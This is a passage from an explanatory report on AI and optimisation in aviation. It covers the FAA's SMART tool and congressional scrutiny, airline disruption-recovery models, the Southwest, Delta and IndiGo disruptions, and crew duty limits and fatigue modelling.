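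Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART before the extension and how air traffic control would keep working if the tool failed. They also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the speed of the rollout (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). They set a deadline of 30 November.

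The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to the Reuters story *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. By 5 December, neither the FAA nor the lawmakers appeared to have published a reply.

The committee's critics are Democrats questioning a Republican administration's flagship programme, so some of their language is predictable. Their most useful questions are factual and don't depend on party, such as whether a signed safety document exists.

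The FAA's general defence is that SMART is only advisory. FAA staff review every recommendation, local managers may decline it, and controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI". This defence addresses the fear that a computer is directing aircraft, but not the concern about overloaded sectors, since a controller with 17 aircraft in a sector meant for 15 is still responsible for keeping them apart.

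### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the extension, the FAA stopped departures across the country, except for medical, law enforcement and critical cargo flights. The stop lasted from about 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. By 7:05 p.m., at least 827 flights had diverted, more than ten times as many as on the storm day at Newark. It was only the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

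The evidence suggests that SMART did not cause the ground stop, although the timing led people to suspect it. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's old telecommunications network. Duffy said that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers the traffic near airports and en route, and that there was "no possible way" it could have affected what happened (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The symptoms fit the officials' explanation. A controller near Chicago told pilots that the facility had lost its radio frequencies and the automation for handing over flights, neither of which SMART provides.

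Duffy's argument covers the data SMART sends to other systems, but SMART also receives about 200 streams of data, some presumably from FAA systems. A complete investigation would check whether this incoming data added to the load on the network, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) reports a more specific explanation from sources, who said that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot, a crash and then the outage. If they are right, the lesson is about how the FAA manages changes to old equipment, which GAO had reported on two months earlier.

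GAO's *AIR TRAFFIC CONTROL SYSTEMS* (2026) examined the wider modernisation programme, for which Congress provided $12.5 billion in 2025. The FAA had made progress, including replacing 2,560 of 5,170 old copper connections with fibre by May 2026. But it had no reliable estimate of the programme's lifetime cost and no integrated schedule for the first phase, only 11,389 separate project schedules. Several projects could therefore install equipment at the same site without coordinating to limit the effect on controllers. GAO recommended a full cost estimate and a single master schedule, and the Department of Transportation partly agreed with both recommendations.

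In 2024, GAO found that more than three-quarters of the FAA's 138 air traffic control systems were unsustainable or potentially so. GAO did not assess SMART in that work, but the findings matter for any tool that depends on these systems. A planning tool cannot repair them, which supports the critics who told Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, that SMART would not solve the bigger problems. The tool may also receive wrong or incomplete data when one of these systems fails.

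### How SMART measures up to the six conditions

The public record covers some of the conditions of controllability much better than others.

| Condition | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Specialists and local managers can reject a recommendation | Whether controllers can override an accepted one, and whether the reports of retaliation are true |
| Information | SMART shows weather, traffic and capacity together | Whether reviewers see the reason for the advice, the age of the data and the likely error |
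| Time | SMART makes most of its recommendations before departure | How many recommendations each reviewer handles, and how long a proper check takes |
| Skill | Lawmakers heard that some staff had little or no notice of the launch | What training staff received, and whether they still practise planning without SMART |
| Fallback | SMART runs alongside existing FAA systems | A tested plan for an outage, or for wrong data that nobody has noticed |
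| Record | The FAA counts reroutes and average savings | Rejected advice, the reasons for rejecting it, and the effects on other flights |

SMART does best on authority and time, largely because it plans ahead and leaves the final decision to people. But the reported retaliation could undermine that authority, since a manager who has seen a colleague punished for raising doubts may accept a weak recommendation despite having the formal right to refuse it. The retaliation reports are unproven, and an independent inquiry could establish whether they are true.

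The evidence is weakest on skill, fallback and the record. Keeping the older systems running is a good start for a fallback, but it protects the operation only if enough people can still use them to plan traffic on a badly disrupted day. The FAA could test this by simulating heavy summer traffic and switching SMART off after it has already filled the spare airspace.

A controllable system must meet all six conditions, so nobody outside the FAA can yet confirm that SMART is controllable. It may still be, since the agency may have done the work and kept it private.

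Federal rules may already require much of that work. If SMART counts as high-impact AI under M-25-21, the FAA had to meet the memorandum's requirements or waive them in writing by April 2026, five months before the launch. The FAA could argue that a planning tool falls outside the safety-critical functions that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, but the lawmakers point out that this decision must also be in writing, and they asked for it in October.

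## How should AI plan the recovery from a disruption?

When a storm or a closed runway reduces the number of flights an airport can take, traffic managers assign the remaining slots. Each airline then decides which flights to delay, which to cancel, and which aircraft and crews to use. An optimiser can search far more of these combinations than a person can, but it can also produce a plan that looks cheap and becomes unworkable two hours later.

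### The recovery problem in symbols

A recovery plan sets a value for each of these variables:

- x(f,a) is 1 if aircraft a flies flight f, and 0 otherwise.
- w(f,k) is 1 if crew member k works on flight f, and 0 otherwise.
- y(f) is 1 if the airline cancels flight f, and 0 otherwise.
- d(f) is the delay of flight f in minutes.
- z(p) is 1 if the passengers with connection p miss it, and 0 otherwise.

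*Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search*, by de Bruin and colleagues at KLM and Utrecht University, adds up the cost of a plan in essentially this way:

cost = Σ x(f,a) · [fly(f,a) + swap(f,a)] + Σ y(f) · cancel(f) + Σ late(f, d(f)) + Σ z(p) · miss(p)

The first sum is the cost of operating each flight with a particular aircraft, plus the cost of a swap, for example when a smaller aircraft leaves some passengers without seats. The second covers cancellations and the third covers delays, including compensation, rebooking and hotels. The last is the cost of missed connections. A longer delay can lower the total, because holding a departure for ten minutes may allow thirty connecting passengers to catch the flight.

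The plan must also obey these constraints:

| Constraint | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | y(f) + Σ x(f,a) = 1, summed over all aircraft | One aircraft flies the flight, or the airline cancels it |
| Turnaround | dep(g) + d(g) ≥ arr(f) + d(f) + turn(a) | An aircraft that flies f and then g has enough time on the ground |
| Location | to(f) = from(g) | Flight g starts where flight f ended |
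| Maintenance | x(m,a) = 1 | Aircraft a receives its planned maintenance m, which the model treats as a flight that nobody can cancel |
| Crew | duty(k) ≤ limit(k), rest(k) ≥ minimum(k) | Each crew member stays within the legal duty and rest times, and has a licence for the aircraft |
| Airport capacity | landings(t) ≤ slots(t) | The airline lands no more flights in period t than it has slots |
| Curfew | arr(f) + d(f) ≤ close(f) | The flight lands before the airport closes for the night |

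Models differ in which of these they include. De Bruin and colleagues, for example, leave out airport slots and curfews and count only pilots as crew. Their plans must return every aircraft and pilot to where the original schedule needs them by the end of the recovery period, which is three days in their tests. Without that rule, an optimiser could save money during the recovery period by leaving aircraft in the wrong cities for later flights.

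### Why airlines solve it in stages

Airlines usually replan aircraft before crews and passengers because aircraft are the scarcest and most expensive resource, and because planning all three together means searching many more combinations. But the resulting aircraft plan may not suit the available crews.

De Bruin and colleagues measured this loss on KLM's European network of about 500 flights a day. They simulated bad days by giving each flight in the air a 25% chance of a delay averaging 30 minutes. Their baseline method passes each delay on to the next flight and cancels flights where that is impossible. Two of the other methods repair the aircraft schedule first, then use the baseline method for crews. The last method repairs the aircraft and crew schedules together. Passenger-related cost means the cost of delays, cancellations and missed connections.

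| Method | Passenger-related cost | Delayed flights | Missed connections | Solving time | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass delays on | Baseline | 42 | 76 | – | 64% |
| Exact aircraft plan, then crews | +47% | 108 | 66 | 1,163 s | 64% |
| Approximate aircraft plan, then crews | −18% | 62 | 54 | 15 s | 94% |
| Aircraft and crews together | −42% | 44 | 45 | 16 s | 100% |

The exact method produced the best possible aircraft plan but the worst overall result. It changed four times as many aircraft assignments as the approximate method in order to find every saving, and many of these changes separated crews from their next flight. When de Bruin and colleagues added a penalty for each changed assignment, the exact method's result improved from 47% worse than the baseline to 3% better.

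The 47% probably overstates what airlines lose in practice, because crew schedulers swap crews and call in reserves, whereas the test only carried the delays forward. The test still shows that an optimiser can worsen outcomes that its cost function leaves out.

### Which methods are fast enough?

An exact method calculates how much more its plan could cost than the cheapest one the model allows. KLM's exact aircraft model got within 0.4% of the optimum, but it had up to 30 minutes for each case, and most recovery decisions must be made sooner.

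Describing the problem more compactly can speed up exact methods. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations*, by Rodrigues and colleagues at the software company Quantumz.io, uses a time-space network, in which each point is an airport at a particular time. Lines between points represent flights or waiting on the ground, and every aircraft that enters a point must also leave it. The system plans aircraft and crews together, taking airport slots into account, and then rebooks passengers with a faster approximate method. Rodrigues and colleagues say it meets operational time limits, though their company has an interest in that result.

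Heuristics give up the guarantee to save time. KLM's method, simulated annealing, starts from the disrupted schedule, picks a problem at random and tries a repair, such as a swap or a delay. It keeps every repair that lowers the cost. It also keeps some that raise the cost, so that the search does not get stuck, with probability

P(keep) = e^(−increase in cost / T)

T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. At a temperature of $1,000, the program has a 37% chance of keeping a change that adds $1,000 to the cost. At $200, the chance of keeping the same change is less than 1%.

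Because a tight schedule leaves little room for repairs, the search temporarily accepts plans in which flights overlap or crews exceed their duty limits. It penalizes each violation and raises the penalty as it runs. This should remove the violations by the end, and in KLM's tests the integrated search solved every case in the comparison. But a growing penalty doesn't guarantee a plan without violations, so for safety the airline must check the final plan.

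One reinforcement-learning program from 2023 learns which type of repair to try next. Developers have mostly tested such programs on artificial schedules.

The table shows recent results, all from the literature review by de Bruin and colleagues except KLM's. The times are only roughly comparable because the problems and computers differed.

| Method | Test | Solving time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
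| Exact (Puchkova and colleagues, 2026) | Up to 467 flights, with crews and passengers | 79 minutes | Plans that follow European duty and rest rules |
| Exact, after machine learning narrows the search (Rashedi and colleagues, 2025) | Aircraft only | About 5 minutes | Close to the cheapest plan |
| Heuristic (de Bruin and colleagues) | About 500 flights a day, with pilots | Under 30 seconds on average | Passenger-related cost about 40% below the baseline |
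| Reinforcement learning (Wang and colleagues, 2025) | Up to 30 aircraft, artificial data | About 10 seconds | Plans for flights, aircraft and crews together |

Which method an airline can use depends on more than speed. Lufthansa Group already uses an integrated system that combines exact and heuristic methods, although its developers have not published solving times. A heuristic that starts from random choices can give different plans for the same disruption. To reproduce a plan later, an airline needs to record the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of choices) along with the data.

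Most evidence on language-model agents comes from related tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment where a model set the landing order of arriving aircraft and reduced both conflicts and total delay. *ALAS* (2025) presents a team of agents for general schedule repair, for example after a machine breaks down. The agents stop reordering tasks when the expected gain doesn't justify the change, which is a useful rule for airlines too. However, the model that writes the plan also checks that the agents follow the plan's constraints, so the check isn't independent.

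*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models as air traffic controllers and found that showing them a worked example made eight of them sound more like a human controller but did not improve their decision scores. Errors also built up over a conversation, and performance recovered when the researchers supplied the correct history. A recovery agent that builds a plan in fifty steps could accumulate errors in the same way.

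A safer use of a language model is to translate between the manager and an optimiser. The manager might type "keep one aircraft free tonight", and the model would turn this into a constraint for the manager to confirm. The optimiser would then plan the recovery.

### When the cheapest plan uses up the spare aircraft

Suppose an airline has three aircraft at its hub, each due to leave on a round trip at 2 p.m. Flight P has 150 passengers, Q has 120 and R has 50. A round trip takes four hours, and the aircraft then needs an hour on the ground. One runway is closed, so the airline can have only one departure an hour, at 2, 3 and 4 p.m.

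The aircraft flying P and Q each have another flight at 8 p.m., which must leave by 8:30 because of a curfew at its destination. The third aircraft flies R and is normally back in time to be the evening spare.

If an hour's delay costs $50 per passenger, the cheapest plan is to send the fullest flights first. Q leaves one hour late and R two hours late, which costs (120 × 1 + 50 × 2) × $50 = $11,000. But the third aircraft then isn't ready until 9 p.m., too late to replace either of the others.

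The airline could instead cancel R for $8,000. With Q's delay, that plan costs $14,000, and the third aircraft stays at the hub. Whether the extra $3,000 is worth paying depends on the chance that one of the other two aircraft cannot fly in the evening. If losing an evening flight costs $30,000, the expected totals are:

| Chance of losing an aircraft | Delay R, no spare | Cancel R, keep a spare |
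|---|---|---|
| 3% (quiet evening) | $11,900 | $14,000 |
| 10% | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| 20% (storms still nearby) | $17,000 | $14,000 |

The cost formula at the start of this section gives $11,000 and $14,000 whatever the weather, because it assumes that nothing else will go wrong. A robust optimiser also counts the cost of later problems:

expected cost = cost of the plan + Σ p(s) · repair(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of a later problem s, and repair(s) is the cost of dealing with it under that plan. Considering many problems takes more computing time, and the probabilities are uncertain. A simpler option is to give a spare aircraft a fixed value, such as $6,000 on a stormy evening, and let the optimiser use the aircraft only when that saves more than this amount.

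The ranking also depends on the other prices. If a passenger-hour of delay is priced above $80, cancelling R is cheaper even if nothing goes wrong in the evening. The prices also don't show which passengers lose out. R's fifty passengers lose their flight mainly to protect people travelling later. A manager may reasonably refuse that trade, but can do so only if the tool shows it.

### Southwest, December 2022

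Between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, Southwest Airlines cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), which imposed a $140 million penalty. The department found that Southwest gave inadequate telephone help, late refunds and late notice of cancellations. Southwest disputes that it broke the law. The order does not examine the crew software, and the best accounts of it come from testimony to the U.S. Senate.

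Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, said in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that a winter storm forced the airline to cancel almost all flights at Denver and then at Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its crews were based. Crews usually work a three-day series of flights, so a crew that could not start left gaps for days afterwards. According to Watterson, Southwest then began cancelling flights shortly before departure instead of in planned batches, and each cancellation changed more crew schedules.

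Southwest's crew software kept running throughout the disruption, but schedulers couldn't record the changes fast enough, and without up-to-date records the software could not reassign crews. The airline's chief executive later said the software was trying to solve problems "that were already in the past".

In a hypothetical disruption where 300 changes arrive each hour and schedulers can process 200, the backlog after ten hours is 1,000 changes. A new change then waits five hours, so the optimiser plans with crew positions that are five hours old. A faster optimiser would not help, because the delay occurs before the data reaches it.

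On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. This reduced the number of new changes and gave staff time to get crews and aircraft into position. The airline returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

The pilots' union blames the design of the systems more than the volume of changes. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, the union's president, Murray (2023), said that one tool planned aircraft and passengers with little regard for crews, and that a separate crew tool could contradict it. Murray also said that very few cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain and first officer, and that Southwest flew 517 aircraft without passengers to reposition them. The union had an interest in criticising management, but its description matches the weakness of aircraft-first planning in the KLM tests. The union also said that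 other airlines used the same crew tool during the storm without trouble, which suggests that the tool alone was not the cause.

Southwest has since spent $112.4 million on its operations control centre, including optimisers for aircraft and crew recovery. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) credited the airline with $11 million of its penalty because of the resulting improvement. Southwest ranked third of ten large US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department attributes this rise to the investment, but Southwest spent over $1 billion on its operations as a whole, so the rankings cannot show how much the optimisers contributed. Good average punctuality is also weak evidence that the crew system would cope with another storm of that size.

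### Delta, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Most airlines recovered within a few days. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

Delta Air Lines' *July 2024 operation* (2024), a series of daily updates, explains why the airline's recovery took longer. About half of Delta's IT systems ran on Windows, and staff had to repair and restart each affected one by hand. The applications then needed time to synchronise. The system that puts a full crew on every flight needed the most time and manual work. Chief executive Ed Bastian said that a crew-tracking tool was "unable to effectively process the unprecedented number of changes",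 as quoted by The Washington Times (2024).

By 23 July, Delta had cut its backlog in building crews' trips by 75% in 36 hours. It started 25 July with no cancellations. Fortune (2024) reports that more than 90% of Delta's seats were already booked that weekend, so even a perfect crew plan would have left many passengers waiting.

The Transportation Department closed its investigation of Delta in June 2026 without seeking penalties, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike* (2026). The department's closing statement covers refunds, baggage and help for disabled passengers, and makes no finding about crew tracking. Delta and CrowdStrike are still suing each other over who was to blame.

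Southwest's crew records fell behind while its software was working, and Delta's crew system had to catch up after an outage. Neither event was an AI failure, but an AI planner would depend on the same records. It could also make a backlog worse by producing changes faster than staff can carry them out.

### Safeguards for a recovery planner

A separate program should check every plan against the constraints, using the live crew and maintenance records rather than the optimiser's copy of them. It has to do this when the optimiser produces the plan and again when the manager approves it, since a crew may have left in the meantime. The check must also cover the plan as a whole, because if a manager accepts only half of a crew swap, two flights may end up with the same pilot.

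Even an independent check can approve an impossible plan if the live records are out of date. The program should measure how long the oldest unprocessed change has been waiting. If that wait exceeds a set limit, perhaps 15 minutes, the planner should stop proposing crew changes for the affected flights until staff have confirmed where the crews are.

The airline also needs to limit how many changes each plan makes. If staff can carry out r changes an hour and the optimiser issues a new plan every h hours, the limit is:

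changes per plan ≤ r × h

At 200 changes an hour and one plan every 15 minutes, each plan would be limited to 50 changes. De Bruin and colleagues found that penalizing changes to assignments greatly reduced the number of changes but raised costs somewhat. Unlike a penalty, a fixed limit also holds in a crisis. A manager should still be able to lift the limit for a deliberate reset like Southwest's, which replaced a stream of late cancellations with one large batch.

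The legal minimum safety margin remains a hard constraint. Above that minimum, the optimiser may decide whether to keep a spare aircraft or leave a crew an extra half hour before its legal limit, but the airline should set a value for each such margin before the disruption. Otherwise, the optimiser treats the extra margin as worth nothing.

Managers can judge these trade-offs better if the tool shows two or three plans side by side. For the closed runway, the display could show each plan's cost, the number of passengers whose flights are cancelled, the number of changed assignments, and whether a spare aircraft remains at 8 p.m. The plans must differ meaningfully, because three versions of the cheapest plan offer no real choice. The developer can ensure this by rerunning the optimiser with an extra rule, such as "keep a spare" or "change at most 20 assignments". The display should also show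 when the difference in cost is smaller than the likely error in the estimates.

Staff cannot carry out a plan that changes every few minutes. A manager should be able to freeze the entire plan, or only the flights that leave within the next hour, and the optimiser must leave the frozen part unchanged. The independent check should keep running during a freeze, because a frozen plan can still become illegal if a delay pushes a crew past its duty limit.

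Finally, the airline should test the entire process, including the schedulers, crew records and messages to crews, at several times the normal volume of changes. KLM's simulated bad days averaged 29 overlapping flight assignments, whereas the crisis at Southwest affected about 1,300 flights a day for 13 days. A test could start at twice the volume of the airline's busiest recorded hour and increase until the oldest unprocessed change has waited too long. It should also include a restart with several hours of changes already in the queue, as happened at Delta.

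### When many airlines optimise at once

Each airline's optimiser counts only that airline's costs, but the airlines share airspace. Suppose a storm leaves open a northern route that can take 12 flights an hour and a southern route that takes 10 minutes longer. Two airlines have ten flights each. Both optimisers use the same forecast, which shows enough room on the northern route, and each assigns all ten of its airline's flights to that route.

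Twenty flights then arrive over the hour, one every three minutes, at a route that can accept one every five. They wait a total of 380 minutes. If each airline had sent six flights north and four south, nobody would have waited, and the eight southern flights would have flown 80 extra minutes in total.

Faster re-planning can make this worse. When both optimisers receive data showing that the northern route is full, both may move their flights south, overload that route and then move them back. Each new plan also means more changes for dispatchers and crews.

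The best remedy is for a traffic manager to divide the capacity before the airlines optimise. With six northern places each, neither airline can overload the route, and each can still choose which of its flights use those places. A ground delay programme already divides arrival slots in a similar way, and an optimiser can work quickly within it. In a 2014 study that de Bruin and colleagues describe, a model rescheduled the 71 flights in one programme within a few seconds.

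Fixed shares can also waste places, because one airline may leave some unused while another needs more. The traffic manager can reduce this waste by taking back unused places and offering them to other airlines, with a deadline early enough for them to adjust their crews and fuel plans.

After a large disruption, airlines compete for slots, hotel rooms for stranded crews, and seats on one another's flights. Several of their recovery plans may depend on the same rooms or seats, and an airline that tests its planner alone will miss these conflicts. A better test runs several copies of the planner against one another in the same simulated storm, with shared limits on airspace, seats and hotel rooms.

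## What limits should bind AI that schedules crews?

A recovery planner can only assign crews that the roster has left free. Airlines build rosters with optimisers that try to get as much flying as possible from each crew, and machine learning can speed up the search. If a roster already takes most pilots close to their legal limits, one day of disruption can leave the airline without enough pilots to cover its flights.

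### How airlines build a crew schedule

Planners start weeks ahead by grouping flights into pairings. A pairing is a series of flights, often over several days, that begins and ends at a crew's base. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write programs for scheduling and similar problems, describes the usual approach. The program covers every flight exactly once at the lowest cost:

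minimise Σ c(j) · x(j), subject to Σ a(i,j) · x(j) = 1 for every flight i

Here x(j) is 1 if the airline uses pairing j, and a(i,j) is 1 if that pairing includes flight i. The cost c(j) covers wages, hotels and deadheading (moving crew members as passengers).

A large airline has too many possible pairings to list, so the program begins with a small set and calculates what each flight currently costs to cover. It then looks for a new pairing that costs less than the combined cost of covering its flights, adds it to the set, and repeats until it finds no more. The search should enforce duty limits so that no illegal pairing enters the set.

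The airline then assigns the pairings to individual crew members. At some airlines, crew members bid for ready-made schedules. At others, they state preferences for flights and days off, and an optimiser builds a schedule for each person, as *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning* (2025) explains. On the day of the flight, schedulers swap crews and call in reserves.

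AI can help at each stage. Machine learning can suggest promising pairings or a good first roster, and an optimiser can propose who should take over a flight. A prediction model can also estimate how many people will be absent.

An accurate absence forecast can still lead to a bad decision. If 100 pilots are due to work and each has a 5% chance of being absent, the best forecast is five absences. An airline with exactly five reserves would run short on 38% of days. With nine, it would run short on about 3%, or more often if illness spreads among colleagues. But on most days several of the nine would have nothing to do, so an optimiser that counts only the expected cost of today's flights will assign them other work if it can.

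### The legal limits in four jurisdictions

Duty rules mainly set limits on the length of a flight duty period (from reporting for work to the end of the last flight), the total over a week or longer, and the rest in between. The table covers two pilots whose body clocks match local time and leaves out extensions.

| Limit | United States | European Union | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest duty by day | 14 h | 13 h | 14 h | 13 h |
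| Duty starting at 1 a.m. | 9 h | 11 h | 12 h | 10 h, with at most two landings |
| Total in 7 days | 60 h | 60 h | 60 h | 60 h |
| Flying time | 100 h in 28 days, 1,000 h in a year | 100 h in 28 days, 900 h in a calendar year | 100 h in a month, 900 h in a year | 100 h in 28 days, 1,000 h in a year |
| Rest before a duty | 10 h | As long as the last duty, and at least 12 h at base or 10 h away | 10 h | As long as the last duty, and at least 12 h |
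| Longer weekly rest | 30 h | 36 h with two nights | 48 h in every six days | 48 h with two nights |

The main American figures come from eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* and *Cumulative limitations*. Most of the Indian ones come from a draft of *Duty Period, Flight Duty Period, Flight Time Limitations and Prescribed Rest Periods* by India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), and the final text may differ in places. The weekly totals are not quite equivalent because the American and Chinese rules count only flight duty, while the European and Indian ones also count other work.

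A pilot who reports at 1 a.m. may work for up to 9 hours in the United States and 12 in China, although people's bodies are much the same in both. Each limit reflects cost and negotiation as well as science, so a duty just inside it isn't necessarily safe. Under the Indian draft, the figures are "outer limits" and airlines are to plan with a buffer below them.

### A legal duty that exhausts the pilot

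Suppose an American pilot has a day off, wakes at 7 a.m. after a full night's sleep, and reports for work at 10 p.m. The duty has two flights and ends at 9 a.m.

| Check | Limit | This duty |
|---|---|---|
| Flight duty period | 11 h | 11 h |
| Flying time | 8 h | 7 h |
| Rest beforehand | 10 h, with 8 h available for sleep | 36 h, with a full night |
| Flight duty in 7 days | 60 h | 45 h |

The schedule passes every check, yet a pilot who did not nap has been awake for 22 hours at 5 a.m., when the body clock is near its lowest point, and for 26 hours when the duty ends at 9 a.m. The airline may then give the pilot ten hours off, until 7 p.m., and schedule another night duty of up to 12 hours.

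The rules require an opportunity to sleep, but a pilot may not be able to fall asleep when given one. Under the American rest rule, reproduced in *14 CFR 117.25* by the US pilots' union ALPA, a pilot whose rest period won't provide an opportunity for eight uninterrupted hours of sleep must tell the airline and may not report for duty. A quiet hotel room from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. meets that requirement even if the pilot lies awake for half that time.

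### What a fatigue model adds

A biomathematical fatigue model estimates how sleepy someone will be. Its main inputs are when the person sleeps and the time of day. Because airlines rarely know when crews actually sleep, most models predict this from the roster. A simplified version of one standard model is:

sleepiness ≈ 10.9 − 0.6 × (S + C)

S = 2.4 + 11.6 × e^(−0.0353 × hours awake)

C = 2.5 × cos(2π × (clock time − 16.8) / 24)

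S represents the alertness left from the last sleep, in this case a full night, and C represents the body clock. The result is a score on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). For this pilot, the model gives about 3 at 3 p.m. and 7.8 at 5 a.m. A score of 8 means a person is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake.

If the pilot had napped from 4 to 7 p.m., the score at 5 a.m. would be about 6.4. The roster is the same either way, so the prediction depends heavily on a nap the airline can only guess at. IATA (2025), the airlines' trade association, warns that predicted sleep may not match actual sleep, and that models may be better at detecting fatigue from lost sleep than from long duties and heavy workload.

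Researchers validate a model by comparing its predictions with the sleep records, sleepiness ratings and reaction-test results of crews on real duties. A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about many individuals. If it predicts a sleepiness score of 6 and pilots' real scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 9% of them are at 8 or higher. Australia's regulator warned in CASA (2010) that fatigue decisions cannot be based on predictions alone, and IATA still says that predictions describe the population average.

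A good score therefore cannot show that a particular pilot is fit to fly, and it is not enough to justify a duty beyond the legal limits. In an annex on rosters that exceed those limits, IATA (2025) says that airlines should supplement a model's results with data from actual operations.

An optimiser makes the fatigue model's errors more harmful. If an airline bans every duty with a predicted fatigue score above 7, the optimiser will plan many duties at 6.9 because they provide the most flying. The limit removes duties that the model wrongly rates as too tiring but keeps those it wrongly rates as acceptable, so the finished roster will tend to be more tiring than the model predicts.

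### IndiGo, December 2025

DGCA announced stricter duty rules in January 2024, after analysing pilots' rosters and fatigue reports. According to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Airline operators to comply with revised regulations by 1st June 2024* (2024), the rules raised weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours, moved the end of the night period from 5 to 6 a.m., and cut the maximum number of night landings from six to two. The second phase took effect on 1 November 2025, after delays. Vashisht (2025) reported in *DGCA To Ease Pilot Duty Time Rules From November 1* that DGCA still allowed up to three night landings for six months.

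IndiGo, India's largest airline, thus had almost 22 months to prepare. The aviation minister told parliament that the airline had assured the government of full compliance (Naidu, in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*). Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers.

A DGCA committee blamed "over-optimisation", poor preparation for the new rules, deficient software support and weak management. IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximise duty periods, with "minimal recovery margins", according to the committee's findings, reported by FlightGlobal. The airline also relied heavily on deadheading, where crews travel as passengers to their next assignment, and on late changes of aircraft. Both make a roster more fragile. For example, if a deadheading crew's flight is late, the flight they are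 due to operate is delayed too.

The published findings do not specify what was wrong with the software, so they do not establish that an algorithm caused the crisis. According to TaxTMI, IndiGo told DGCA that it had needed more crew than it expected, which suggests a bad estimate as well as a tight roster. A better optimiser would not have supplied the missing pilots, nor would it have fixed the crew records at Southwest or Delta.

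On 5 December, DGCA exempted IndiGo's Airbus A320 fleet from the new night rules until 10 February 2026. The exemption returned the end of the night period to 5 a.m. and allowed pilots up to six night landings, according to Outlook India's *IndiGo Gets Breathing Room*. The regulator also withdrew a rule that barred airlines from counting a pilot's leave as weekly rest (South First).

In January, DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees ($2.45 million). *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) reports that DGCA also warned several executives and ordered the airline to remove the head of its operations control centre from operational duties. IndiGo had to pledge a further 500 million rupees as a guarantee, which it gets back in stages as DGCA certifies its reforms.

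Most of the fine was a charge of 3 million rupees a day for 68 days of breaking the new duty rules, according to The News Minute's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore over December flight disruptions*. Those days run from 5 December to 10 February, the same period as the exemption, and 24 of them were still to come when Sharma reported the fine. In effect, IndiGo paid about $33,000 a day to operate outside the rules, or $18 per flight at 1,800 flights a day. An optimiser could treat a fine that small as an ordinary operating cost.

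### Should the limits have given way?

The best argument for the exemption is that without it, IndiGo would have cancelled more flights, hurting passengers who had done nothing wrong. The extra risk on any one night flight was also probably small. DGCA said the exemption "in no way amounts to dilution of safety requirements", as quoted in Rediff's *DGCA Exempts IndiGo Amid Flight Disruptions*. DGCA also reviewed IndiGo's progress every two weeks and placed officials in the airline's operations control centre.

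That statement is hard to reconcile with the regulator's own reasons for the rule in 2024, when it said that fewer night landings would make flying safer. If so, allowing six again gave up some of that safety. Officials in a control centre can check whether the airline follows its plan but not how tired its pilots are, and DGCA does not appear to have published any fatigue measurements from those 68 days.

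IndiGo could also have flown less. It reduced its schedule from 8 December, and Southwest had recovered in 2022 by cancelling two-thirds of its flights for three days. Cancelling flights also strands passengers, but it doesn't make up for bad planning by putting tired crews and their passengers at risk. Naidu said India's other airlines were operating smoothly, which suggests airlines could follow the new rules if they planned for them. However, IndiGo's rivals are smaller and may fly less at night.

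Exemptions also discourage airlines from paying for spare pilots, because an airline that does so gains little if the regulator relaxes the rules for a competitor that did not. In October 2026, DGCA extended the industry-wide relaxations for the third time, until 31 March 2027, Sam reports in *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027*. An official said this would be the last extension.

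The case supports the principle that a regulator should not relax a safety limit because an optimised schedule left no slack. A sudden outside event is different if airlines could not have rostered for it in advance. In spring 2026, for example, DGCA temporarily allowed longer duties on some long-haul flights that had to avoid airspace in West Asia (National Herald's *DGCA eases pilot duty time limits for long-haul flights amid airspace disruptions*). Once the longer route becomes routine, however, the airline can add a pilot or stop the service, so the reason for the exemption disappears.

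### The employers' case

Crew is one of an airline's largest costs, so small improvements can save a lot of money. American Airlines reported in 1991 that its pairing optimiser, which used conventional methods, saved over $20 million a year, or about 1.5% of crew costs of more than $1.3 billion. The KLM tests of joint aircraft and crew recovery found larger savings, but only in simulation. There is little published evidence of what machine learning has added in daily use, or of whether crews are more or less tired afterwards.

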